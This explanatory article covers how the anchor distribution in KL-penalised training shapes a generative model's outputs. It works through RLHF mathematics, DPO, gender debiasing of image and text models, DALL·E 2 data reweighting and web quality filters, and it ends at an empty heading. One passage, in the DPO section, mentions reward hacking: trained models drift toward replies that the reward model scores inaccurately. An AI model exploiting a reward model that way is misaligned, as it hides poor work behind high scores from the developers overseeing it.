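# Choosing the reference distribution that corrective training penalties pull a model toward

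## What a corrective penalty is and what it pulls toward

A corrective penalty is a term that developers add to a generative model's training objective to keep its outputs near a chosen distribution, called the anchor or reference distribution. The penalty grows as the outputs move further from the anchor. Some developers use it to keep a model fluent and varied while they train it toward another goal. Others use it to change a tendency directly, such as how often an image generator draws a woman when the prompt names a profession. In both cases someone has to choose the anchor, and much of the trained model's behavior depends on that choice.

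A generative model can be treated as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply y, and an image model does the same for pictures, though less explicitly. (The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where such a distribution is called a policy.) Each reply is one draw from the distribution and shows very little about it. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model 100 times for a story about a nurse in the UK. A single story with a female nurse is unremarkable, so the skew is visible only across many stories, when hardly any of the nurses are men.

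### The objective and the three choices in it

Suppose a developer has a reward r(y), a number that scores each output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons between outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that a model trained only to maximise average reward would, at the optimum, put all its probability on the best-scoring output, or on the few outputs that tie for best. This would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly. Milder versions of this collapse, with less fluent and more repetitive text, have appeared in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

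The standard remedy subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over outputs drawn from the model π. The divergence D measures how far π is from the anchor π_ref, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Where training uses a task loss instead of a reward, the penalty is added to the loss. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) did this with BERT-type models, which fill in masked words. Its main term was the divergence between the model's gender split for each profession and a desired split, and a smaller language-modelling loss preserved the model's ordinary performance.

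The anchor, the divergence and the strength are three separate choices in the objective. The strength, β, is the easiest to adjust, and adjusting it does not change what the penalty pulls toward. Korbak and colleagues describe β as fixing how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the anchor. It can vary during training. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models chose a target distance from the anchor and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. The controller raised β by at most 2 per cent per update when the model had drifted too far and lowered it when the model had drifted too little. Later recipes mostly use a small fixed β, and several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents have no penalty toward a reference model.

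### KL divergence, in both directions

The usual divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average log ratio of an output's probability under p to its probability under q, taken over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

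If a model's pictures are 50% men and 50% women, and the anchor is 90% men and 10% women, the KL divergence of the model from the anchor is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Because the result depends on the order of the distributions, KL is not a distance in the everyday sense, although people who train models often call it one.

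The order matters most when one distribution gives an output zero probability. KL(p‖q) is infinite if p gives any probability to an output that q rules out, but an output that only p rules out adds nothing to it. RLHF normally uses KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, which penalises the model for producing outputs that the reference would not. Lambert shows that developers can estimate it with little compute by sampling text from the model, scoring it under both the model and the reference, and subtracting the log-probabilities. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's outputs and penalises the model for failing to produce them. Ordinary supervised training minimises the forward KL, up to a constant, with the dataset as the reference. Shrestha and Srinivasan also put the desired distribution first, so they use a forward KL too.

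In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that when a KL penalty is added to a reward, the variety of a model's outputs depends mainly on β, the rewards and the anchor's own probabilities. They consider the common rule of thumb, that reverse KL makes a model settle on a few outputs and forward KL makes it cover everything, a poor guide here. The rule describes models too rigid to match their target. A flexible model can reach the target with either direction of KL, and when the KL term is a penalty added to a reward, its direction changes the target itself.

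### The distribution that the objective is really aiming at

With the reverse-KL penalty, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each output's probability under the anchor by a factor that rises exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the results.

The proof is short. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Put that expression into the objective in place of r. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

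J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result this way, using only the fact that KL is never negative. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a Lagrange multiplier instead. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that one method for training image diffusion models has the same optimum, apart from a factor of two in the exponent.

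Maximising J is the same as matching π*, which is π_ref reweighted towards outputs with higher reward. So the penalty, like the reward, helps define the goal. A developer who has picked r, β and π_ref has specified a complete distribution over outputs, even if no one has examined it.

Three properties of π* matter for everything that follows.

An output with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability, because multiplying zero by any finite factor gives zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks with right and wrong answers, showing that if the reference model never produces a correct answer to a prompt, neither does the optimum. Real language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero. As Zhao points out, they give nearly every token some probability, but a whole reply can still be so unlikely that training will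 hardly ever sample it. The property is also specific to the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty is a different distribution, which can give probability to outputs that have none under the anchor when those outputs have the highest rewards.

Two outputs with equal reward keep the anchor's ratio. Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

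ln( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the rewards match, the last term, which contains β, is zero. Lowering β therefore won't reduce an unwelcome habit that the trained model has inherited if the reward is the same with or without the habit. GX-Chen and colleagues confirm this in small simulations, and the same holds for a forward-KL penalty.

As β grows, the optimum approaches the anchor, because exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every output. A very small β concentrates the model on the outputs with the highest reward, but the result still depends on the anchor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the case where every output either passes or fails. As β approaches zero in that case, the optimum approaches the anchor restricted to passing outputs, with their relative proportions unchanged.

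The formula describes the optimum the developer has asked for, but a training run may not reach it. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly. Dymetman argues that in that case, lowering β tends to concentrate the model on a handful of passing outputs, so it loses the anchor's proportions.

### The anchor as a prior

Korbak and colleagues offer an influential reading of the formula as Bayesian inference, which multiplies a prior distribution by a term for the evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. The optimum has the same form, with the anchor as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence term, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF updates an earlier model using the reward as evidence about which outputs are good, and the penalty is what makes the procedure an update.

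The Bayesian reading separates two faults that look alike in a model's behavior. A developer can specify the wrong posterior, or specify the right one and fail to train the model close to it. The paper acknowledges that this reading does not explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments, and that it gives little help in choosing β or any other setting.

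The word "prior" is also a somewhat awkward name for the reference model, even though the model plays that role in the mathematics. A prior normally records what somebody believes before seeing the evidence. A reference model that draws chief executives as men nine times in ten reflects what an earlier round of training happened to leave behind, and perhaps nobody would defend that ratio as a belief about chief executives or as a view on how to draw them.

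### One prompt and four anchors

There are three kinds of anchor. A data anchor comes from a dataset or from measured statistics about the world. A reference model is a frozen model, usually an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. A normative target specifies how outputs should be distributed, regardless of how they are distributed in the data or the reference model. For example, *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) lets the user specify the proportions.

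An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Given the prompt "a chief executive", the earlier model draws a man 90% of the time. Men make up 75% of the training images for that phrase and 70% of the actual workforce, and parity would be 50%. These are four possible anchors (the training images and the workforce figures are both data anchors), and each is a true description of something or a position somebody could hold.

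If the reward scores pictures of men and women equally, the trained model reproduces the split in whichever anchor the developer chose, by the equal-reward property. If the reward instead favours pictures of women by a fixed gap, training multiplies the anchor's odds of a woman against a man by exp(gap/β). A gap of β·ln 9, about 2.2β, multiplies them by nine. The result is an even split if the anchor is the earlier model, where the odds were one to nine, and 90% women if the anchor is already at parity.

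| Anchor | Women under the anchor | Women after a gap of β·ln 9 | Gap that gives 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10% | 50% | 2.20β |
| Training images | 25% | 75% | 1.10β |
| Workforce | 30% | 79% | 0.85β |
| Parity | 50% | 90% | 0 |

Whether a correction is right thus depends on the anchor. GX-Chen and colleagues state that two outputs become equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the anchor. For two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and known reference probabilities, this condition predicts that the more likely answer at the optimum changes at a β of about 0.13. In their simulation, the change came between 0.15 and 0.10. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same idea for whole distributions. If the reward equals β times the log-ratio of the wanted distribution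 to the anchor, the optimum is exactly the wanted distribution. Because this reward depends on the anchor, replacing the reference model without changing the reward moves the optimum away from the wanted distribution.

This could happen unintentionally. Suppose the developer trains the 90/10 model to parity, adopts the result as the new reference model, and runs the same training again. The second round starts from 50/50 and ends at 90% women. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* notes more generally that repeated updates to the reference can accumulate tilt.

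The example also shows that when β is very small, the anchor determines which output is favored only if the rewards are almost equal. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of only 0.0022 is enough to move the 90/10 split to parity. A reward model that favored either gender by 0.1, which might well go unnoticed, would multiply the odds of that gender by more than 10⁴³.

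The training data can supply two different reference distributions for the same word, depending on which captions are counted. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with the captioned images used to train it. For "engineer", 25% of the training images showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones, so the model seemed to have exaggerated the skew in its data. But the share was also 10% among training images whose captions did not mention gender, which is how people usually phrase a prompt.

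The choice of anchor can also determine whether a model needs correcting at all. Shrestha and Srinivasan, who define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, found no bias in several Llama and Qwen chat models when the desired split between men and women was 50/50, but notable bias when it matched US labour statistics. Jiang and colleagues tested some of the same models and found nearly the opposite, with outputs closer to the real-world figures than to an even split. The most likely reason is that Shrestha and Srinivasan compared how readily a model accepts set sentences containing male and female words, while Jiang and colleagues counted what it wrote when asked. A developer therefore has to choose what the anchor is a distribution over, as well as the distribution itself.

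### Penalties, reweighted data and rewritten prompts

A penalty is one of three common ways to move a model toward a target distribution, and someone who sees only the model's outputs may not be able to tell which one a developer used.

Reweighting changes the data. In the example, a developer could count each training image of a female chief executive three times, which turns 75/25 into an even split, and then train as usual. Reweighting can also aim at the same tilted target π* that the penalty defines. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies this approach, using supervised training on weighted samples from the reference model. However, weights can only redistribute probability among examples the developer has. An output with probability p is missing from N samples with probability (1−p)^N, so a developer needs about 3,000 samples to be 95% sure of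 having at least one example of an output that appears once in a thousand draws. Reweighting also acts only through the dataset it is applied to. If a later stage of training pulls the model elsewhere, the earlier reweighting does not counter it, whereas a penalty does for as long as it stays in the objective.

Prompt rewriting edits some requests before the model receives them, for example by adding "woman" to a share of the prompts for a chief executive. The editing rule sets the target, and the model itself doesn't change, so developers can use this method on a model whose weights they cannot modify. The result still depends on what the model draws by default. If the rule adds "woman" to half the prompts, the 90/10 model returns 55% women, because it also draws women for 10% of the unedited prompts. To reach parity, the rule would have to edit four prompts in nine or assign a gender to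 every prompt.

Jiang and colleagues tested versions of all three on the same task, generating short outputs about people in various occupations, with the target set at either real-world statistics or an even split. Their own method combines two losses. The model first emits a special token that stands for an attribute such as "male" or "female", and a KL term pulls the probabilities of those tokens toward the target. A second loss makes the text that follows agree with the token, and it compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. The full objective therefore has two references, a stated target for the attribute and the frozen model for the rest of the text, which is sensible because a 50/50 target doesn't specify how to write a sentence.

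Before any correction, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an average gap of 0.267 between the shares it produced and the shares wanted, over six settings that covered gender, race and sentiment. Stating the target in the prompt raised the gap to 0.311. Training on data built to the target's proportions lowered it to 0.135, and training with the combined losses lowered it to 0.085. The prompting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts told the model what percentages to produce over many replies, and each reply is a separate draw that cannot depend on the others. The experiment did not test a rule that assigns a gender to each request, which would avoid this problem.

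The averages also don't show that the better method can depend on the target. For gender in US occupations with parity as the target, the specially built data did slightly better than the combined losses, 0.051 against 0.061. With real-world statistics as the target, the same kind of data moved the model further from the target, from 0.130 to 0.247, while the combined losses brought it down to 0.086. This may be because the model has to learn only one ratio for parity but a different one for each occupation to match the labour statistics.

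None of the methods reduced the gender error much when Jiang and colleagues asked for a "day in the life" story instead of a short answer. For US occupations with parity as the target, the Qwen model's error was 0.38 both before correction and after training with the combined losses. They attribute this to the model's existing associations between gender and occupation becoming harder to override as the text gets longer.

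## Anchoring to data: training sets, reweighting and statistics about the world

A data anchor can describe either a dataset or the world. The two differ because a dataset contains only what people chose to photograph, caption and put online, minus whatever the developer's filters removed. People often use one in place of the other because a dataset's pictures and texts come from the world.

The gap between a training set and the world can be large. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had crowdworkers label the people in a sample of Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned web images. The workers perceived 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women. A generator that matched this dataset perfectly would draw about nine men for every five women, although the world has roughly equal numbers of each.

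Anchoring a model to statistics about the world can still correct it. For 14 US occupations, Jiang and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate the skew in the actual workforce before any fine-tuning. A penalty toward labour statistics would have made those outputs less skewed, though still not balanced.

### How OpenAI reweighted the data for DALL·E 2

In a 2022 post, OpenAI described how it prepared the data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. To keep the model from producing violent or sexual pictures, the company built classifiers to find such images and removed them before training. It set the classifiers to miss as few as possible. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

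To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised ways more often than men, and the classifiers may also have been biased.

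Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. That change is small compared with the one in the pictures of chief executives. Perhaps the filters removed images of businesswomen at a much higher rate than images of women in general, or perhaps the model exaggerated a modest shift in the data. Caption counts for chief executives would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI published none.

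The remedy was to weight the remaining images so that the filtered dataset would behave like the unfiltered one. The post's example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, which leaves two cats for every dog. Doubling the training loss on every dog photo restores the even split.

Real images don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so the company estimated the weights with another classifier:

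1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. Its output is P(unfiltered | image).
3. Give each image in the filtered dataset the weight P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).
4. Train the generator, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Because step 1 draws equally from both datasets, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to p_unfiltered(x)/p_filtered(x), which is how much rarer the filters made that kind of image. In the toy dataset, the ratio is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 for dogs and (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75 for cats. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, which restores the equal shares they had before filtering.

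The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. OpenAI worried that a powerful one might learn the exact rule its filters applied. A filter that removes 5% of the dataset makes every image it keeps more common by the same factor, 1/0.95, so a perfect classifier would give all the remaining images the same weight and correct nothing. The company therefore used a simple linear classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Such a classifier can detect broad categories without making confident predictions about individual images. The weights therefore restore the original mix of whatever categories a simple classifier can detect but, like any weights, cannot bring back the removed images.

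After reweighting, the company counted the captions again, this time weighting each caption by its image's weight. One of the two words was now 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and the other was 1% more frequent. The post lists the words as "man" and "woman" but gives their reductions before reweighting as 14% and 6%, the reverse of what it reported earlier. Most likely, "woman" went from a 14% reduction to a 1% reduction, and "man" from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The company also fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had revealed the problem, but it gave no counts of generated images.

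All of these results measure closeness to the unfiltered data, because that was the anchor. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women for "a ceo", and OpenAI expected that most of this came from the training data. Perfect reweighting would therefore have produced a model that still drew mostly male chief executives. OpenAI said that fixing the original dataset's biases was beyond the scope of the post.

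OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. It could then keep more training data, and the bias against generating women fell. By default, the new model still tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, which the company addressed by rewriting prompts.

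### Where the method came from

OpenAI compared its approach to that of *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), which instead anchors the model to a small dataset whose proportions the developer trusts. A classifier learns to tell this dataset from a much larger, skewed one, and its odds, adjusted for the sizes of the datasets, give each image in the larger dataset a weight of p_ref(x)/p_bias(x). The generator then trains on both datasets together, with every trusted image at a weight of 1. The images don't need labels for gender or any other attribute.

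Choi and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They made a reference set with equal numbers of women and men, and a larger set that was 90% women. A generator trained only on the reference set produced no recognisable faces, so the larger set was needed. Compared with training on all the images equally, reweighting reduced the gap between the generated gender split and the reference split by 49.3% on average. In one batch of 100 generated faces, a gender classifier labelled 52 as women and 48 as men. The reduction was 23.9% when the larger set was 80% women, and 32.5% when the reference set covered both gender and hair colour. Reweighting lowered image quality slightly.

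The "small" reference sets ranged from a tenth of the skewed set's size to its full size, and a tenth of DALL·E 2's training data would be tens of millions of trusted images. Choi and colleagues present the lack of labels as an advantage, but it also means that the classifier picks up any difference between the two datasets. If the trusted photographs happened to come from studios, the weights would favor studio portraits, even though nobody had chosen that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a dataset without bias may not exist.

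The paper also assumes that both datasets have the same support, meaning that any kind of image in one could appear in the other. This assumption fails for DALL·E 2, whose filters were meant to remove some kinds of image completely. The weak classifier is a way to get useful weights despite this.

Later work has concentrated on estimating the ratio more accurately. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) deals with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image over many steps. With few reference images, a classifier's ratio is unreliable for clean images but becomes more accurate as noise blurs the differences between the datasets. The method therefore computes a separate weight at each noise level. *MMD Guidance* (2026) steers an existing diffusion model toward a small set of reference images during generation, without further training. The paper warns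 that any biases in those images may show up in the results.

Holding a model to the proportions in its own training data is an older idea than any of these. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied models that recognise what is happening in a picture. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images for "cooking", but the trained model identified a man in only 16% of cooking images.

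The correction leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its predictions for the whole test set together. For each activity, the share of men in the predictions must be within 0.05 of the share in the training data. Because this rule applies to the predictions as a group, the algorithm works in rounds. It labels every image, checks the ratios, raises a penalty on labels that push a ratio outside its allowed range, and labels everything again, up to 100 times. These penalties are Lagrange multipliers, similar to the adjustable β of early RLHF, except that each activity has its own and they act on predictions after training.

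The correction had a limited effect. The share of men in cooking images rose from 16% to 20%. Across all activities in the test set, the average exaggeration of a gender skew fell from 0.042 to 0.025, with almost no loss of accuracy, but 102 activities still broke their constraint, down from 149. Complete success would have raised the share of men in cooking images to about a third, because that is their share in the training set. Shrestha and Srinivasan's 2025 method, in some ways a successor, replaces the training set's ratios with a desired distribution.

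### The anchor inside a quality filter

Few developers reweight their data for fairness, but nearly all filter web data for quality, often with the same kind of classifier. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. The filter is a classifier trained to tell a reference collection (Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended) from random web text. Documents that resemble the reference collection get high scores and are more likely to enter the training data.

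Filtering on such a score can shift a dataset further than reweighting would. Weighting each example by p_ref(x)/p_bias(x) reproduces the reference distribution, but keeping only the examples with the highest ratios does not. In the filtered cat-and-dog dataset, a third of the images are dogs, and every dog has a higher ratio than every cat. Keeping the top 30% would therefore leave only dogs, even though the reference distribution is half cats.

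Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the GPT-3 filter favors by scoring 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and linking the schools to census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores, though the individual effects were modest. In a regression on 968 schools, a doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the variables explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

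The sample left out schools without a suitable newspaper website, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other writing. Comparing the scores with other standards of quality gives stronger evidence. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores, with no significant difference. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did. So the filter measures how closely text resembles its reference collection, and calling this quality hides the fact that the collection was chosen as an anchor.

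Image datasets are filtered in a similar way. DataComp, a research benchmark, starts with 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. Its standard recipe uses CLIP to score how well each pair's text and image match, and keeps the top 30%. Stable Diffusion's training data also passed through a CLIP filter, so even the training shares that Seshadri and colleagues compared with the model's output come from a filtered sample of the web. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) repeated DataComp's filtering step on 12.8 million pairs and recorded which pairs passed.

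English captions passed 48% of the time, and captions in the other common languages passed between 0% and 35% of the time. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%. Women who looked between 40 and 69 passed 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 28% for men of the same apparent age, but girls passed more often than boys. Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" had some of the lowest pass rates of any identity terms. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, about 65%.

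Hong and colleagues describe the geographic pattern as a Western bias, but much of it probably comes from language, since CLIP learned from English text. When they looked only at English captions, the differences between Western and non-Western sources shrank, though some remained. Among the countries hosting the most images, India had the highest pass rate, 43%, and Japan the lowest, 10%. They also caution that some groups' images may pass more often because they come from websites with better captions, not because of the people in them. The cause matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair the filter, but less to a developer who uses the filtered data as an anchor, since the male share is 62% either way.

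A similar audit of text shows how hard it is to predict a filter's effects from its reference collection. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on text in mainstream white American English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the text in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which is surprising because a narrow group of people writes Wikipedia.

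### Choosing the target on purpose

In these cases the anchor was a side effect of looking for good data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every data selection method has a target, usually implicit, because researchers keep adjusting their filters until benchmark scores improve. The paper makes the target explicit with a method called BETR, which ranks web documents by their similarity to example questions from chosen benchmarks and keeps the top 10%.

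Over more than 500 trained models, BETR needed 1.8 to 2.5 times less compute than a strong existing filter, DCLM-Baseline, to reach the same scores on ten standard benchmarks. The researchers then tested models on 39 other benchmarks. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on one web corpus:

| Data selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
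| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Selecting data for the ten standard benchmarks gave the best scores on them and the worst on everything else. The three methods also ranked documents differently, and only 19% of the documents in their top tenths were the same. This is good evidence that selection moves a model toward a particular target, and that "high-quality data" means little without a stated target.

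Two methods go further in the same direction. *OPUS* (2026) gathers the 30 million tokens of training text most similar to a benchmark and uses them to guide data selection throughout pretraining. In *AutoData* (2026), an AI agent writes the selection code, and different versions of the code are compared by their benchmark results. One recipe, written with GPT-5.5, selects half the dataset at random and the rest partly by how predictable each document is to a Qwen language model, so another developer's model is now part of the anchor.

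Filtered training data may not end up resembling the reference collection that a developer names. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality filters improve models mostly because they remove text that looks like the worst of the web, not because the remaining text is closer to the "high-quality" examples. In some cases, a model trained on the filtered text outperformed one trained on the high-quality examples. The cat-and-dog arithmetic is consistent with this, since a cut-off on the ratio selects whatever is least like the rejected data. Finding out what a filter has anchored a model to requires examining the documents that passed.

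### Is a data anchor neutral?

The argument for calling a data anchor neutral is that the developer can point to a number others can check, and does not have to decide how people ought to appear. This argument suits the DALL·E 2 reweighting well, because OpenAI wanted to undo a side effect of changing its own dataset and still had the original. But a developer who anchors to "the real world" has no original to go back to, and must choose which population, year and categories the number will describe.

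The first choice is which population to match. Jiang and colleagues used separate workforce targets for the UK and the US. When a prompt doesn't mention a country, a model with users in both can match either target or some average of the two. A web corpus averages over its sources very unevenly. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web text by region and cultural topic, found that the amount of text varies between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Datasets and surveys also count different things. A labour survey counts each chief executive once, but a web crawl counts every picture somebody posts, so it can count a famous chief executive many times.

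Labour statistics describe a particular year. Shrestha and Srinivasan used US figures for 2024, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) used averages for 2025. One year makes little difference for most occupations, but a model may stay in use for several, and a fixed target would keep pulling its successors toward outdated figures. A crawl has no single date. Hong and colleagues could find an archive record for only 22.7% of the image addresses they sampled. Most of those dated from the previous ten years, and newer images were somewhat more likely to pass the filter. Neither labour statistics nor a crawl is much use as an anchor for prompts set in an earlier period, such as one about a hospital in 1950.

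The choice of categories is the least visible one. Researchers have to match the everyday words in prompts to the headings that statistical agencies use. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* matches "scientist" to "life, physical, and social science occupations", a group that includes both chemists and economists. The target for "scientist" is therefore an average over jobs that may have different proportions of women. Most of this research also uses only two genders. Zhao and colleagues say that a production system would need a finer analysis, since a target split between men and women leaves no share for anyone else.

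But finer categories are harder to measure. When Garcia and colleagues asked three workers to label each person, all three agreed on gender 92.5% of the time, but on skin tone, using a six-point scale, only 27.1% of the time. Reducing the scale to lighter and darker raised agreement to 80%. The two-level version is more reliable, but a generator could match its proportions without depicting anyone at the darkest end of the six-point scale. Nearly three-quarters of the workers lived in the United States, so the labels also reflect how mostly American observers see other people.

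A category can make up the right share of a dataset and still contain the wrong texts. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in a tiny fraction of the documents in every corpus they examined, including 0.07% in the widely used C4. That figure is probably too high, because their native-speaking annotators saw no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts they checked. Of the C4 texts that did have such features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. Increasing the weight of this material to match the proportion of speakers in the population would mostly give a model more imitation to learn from. The paper also cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English. A developer could reasonably want much more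 of the dialect in the training data, so that a model understands it, without wanting the same share in the model's replies.

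## Anchoring to a reference model, and which model to use

Developers who train language models with a KL penalty usually use a frozen copy of the model they are about to train as the anchor, and rarely take the anchor from data. The copy can assign a probability to any reply, including replies found in no dataset, and the developer doesn't have to decide what the right proportions would be. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, observe that researchers have mostly studied how to apply the penalty and have taken the reference model as given.

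### How the starting checkpoint became the default

Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four outputs, then used those choices to train a reward model built on a pretrained language model. They trained another copy of the same language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original, which was therefore both the anchor and the starting point for the two trained models.

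OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) kept the penalty, and it became standard. By then the anchor was usually a checkpoint that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Cha and Cho point out that anchoring to the starting model is a convention of language-model training. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, originally compared a policy with its own previous version.

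The penalty was meant to keep the model's text fluent and to keep its replies similar to those the reward model could score reliably. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns from comparisons between replies that the initial model wrote, so its scores may become less accurate as the trained model's replies change. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, but that costs more than using a penalty.

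A model can serve both purposes without being good at the task. It needs to write fluently and produce replies that resemble those the reward model was trained on.

### The reference inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires a reference model but not a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of replies in which people preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻.

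The derivation starts from the closed-form optimum, solved for the reward: r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. It then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y⁺ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z, which would be impractical to compute, and leaves a loss that depends only on the probabilities under two models:

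L = −ln σ( β(Δ − Δ_ref) )

Here Δ is ln(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)), the margin by which the model in training favors the preferred reply, and Δ_ref is the same margin under the reference. Because the reference is frozen, Δ_ref is a constant for each pair, and training is meant to raise Δ above it.

The push on each pair is proportional to a weight, σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)). If the model starts as a copy of its reference, Δ equals Δ_ref at first, so every pair begins with a weight of one half. The weight then falls towards zero as Δ rises above Δ_ref.

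### Pairs that stop being learned too early

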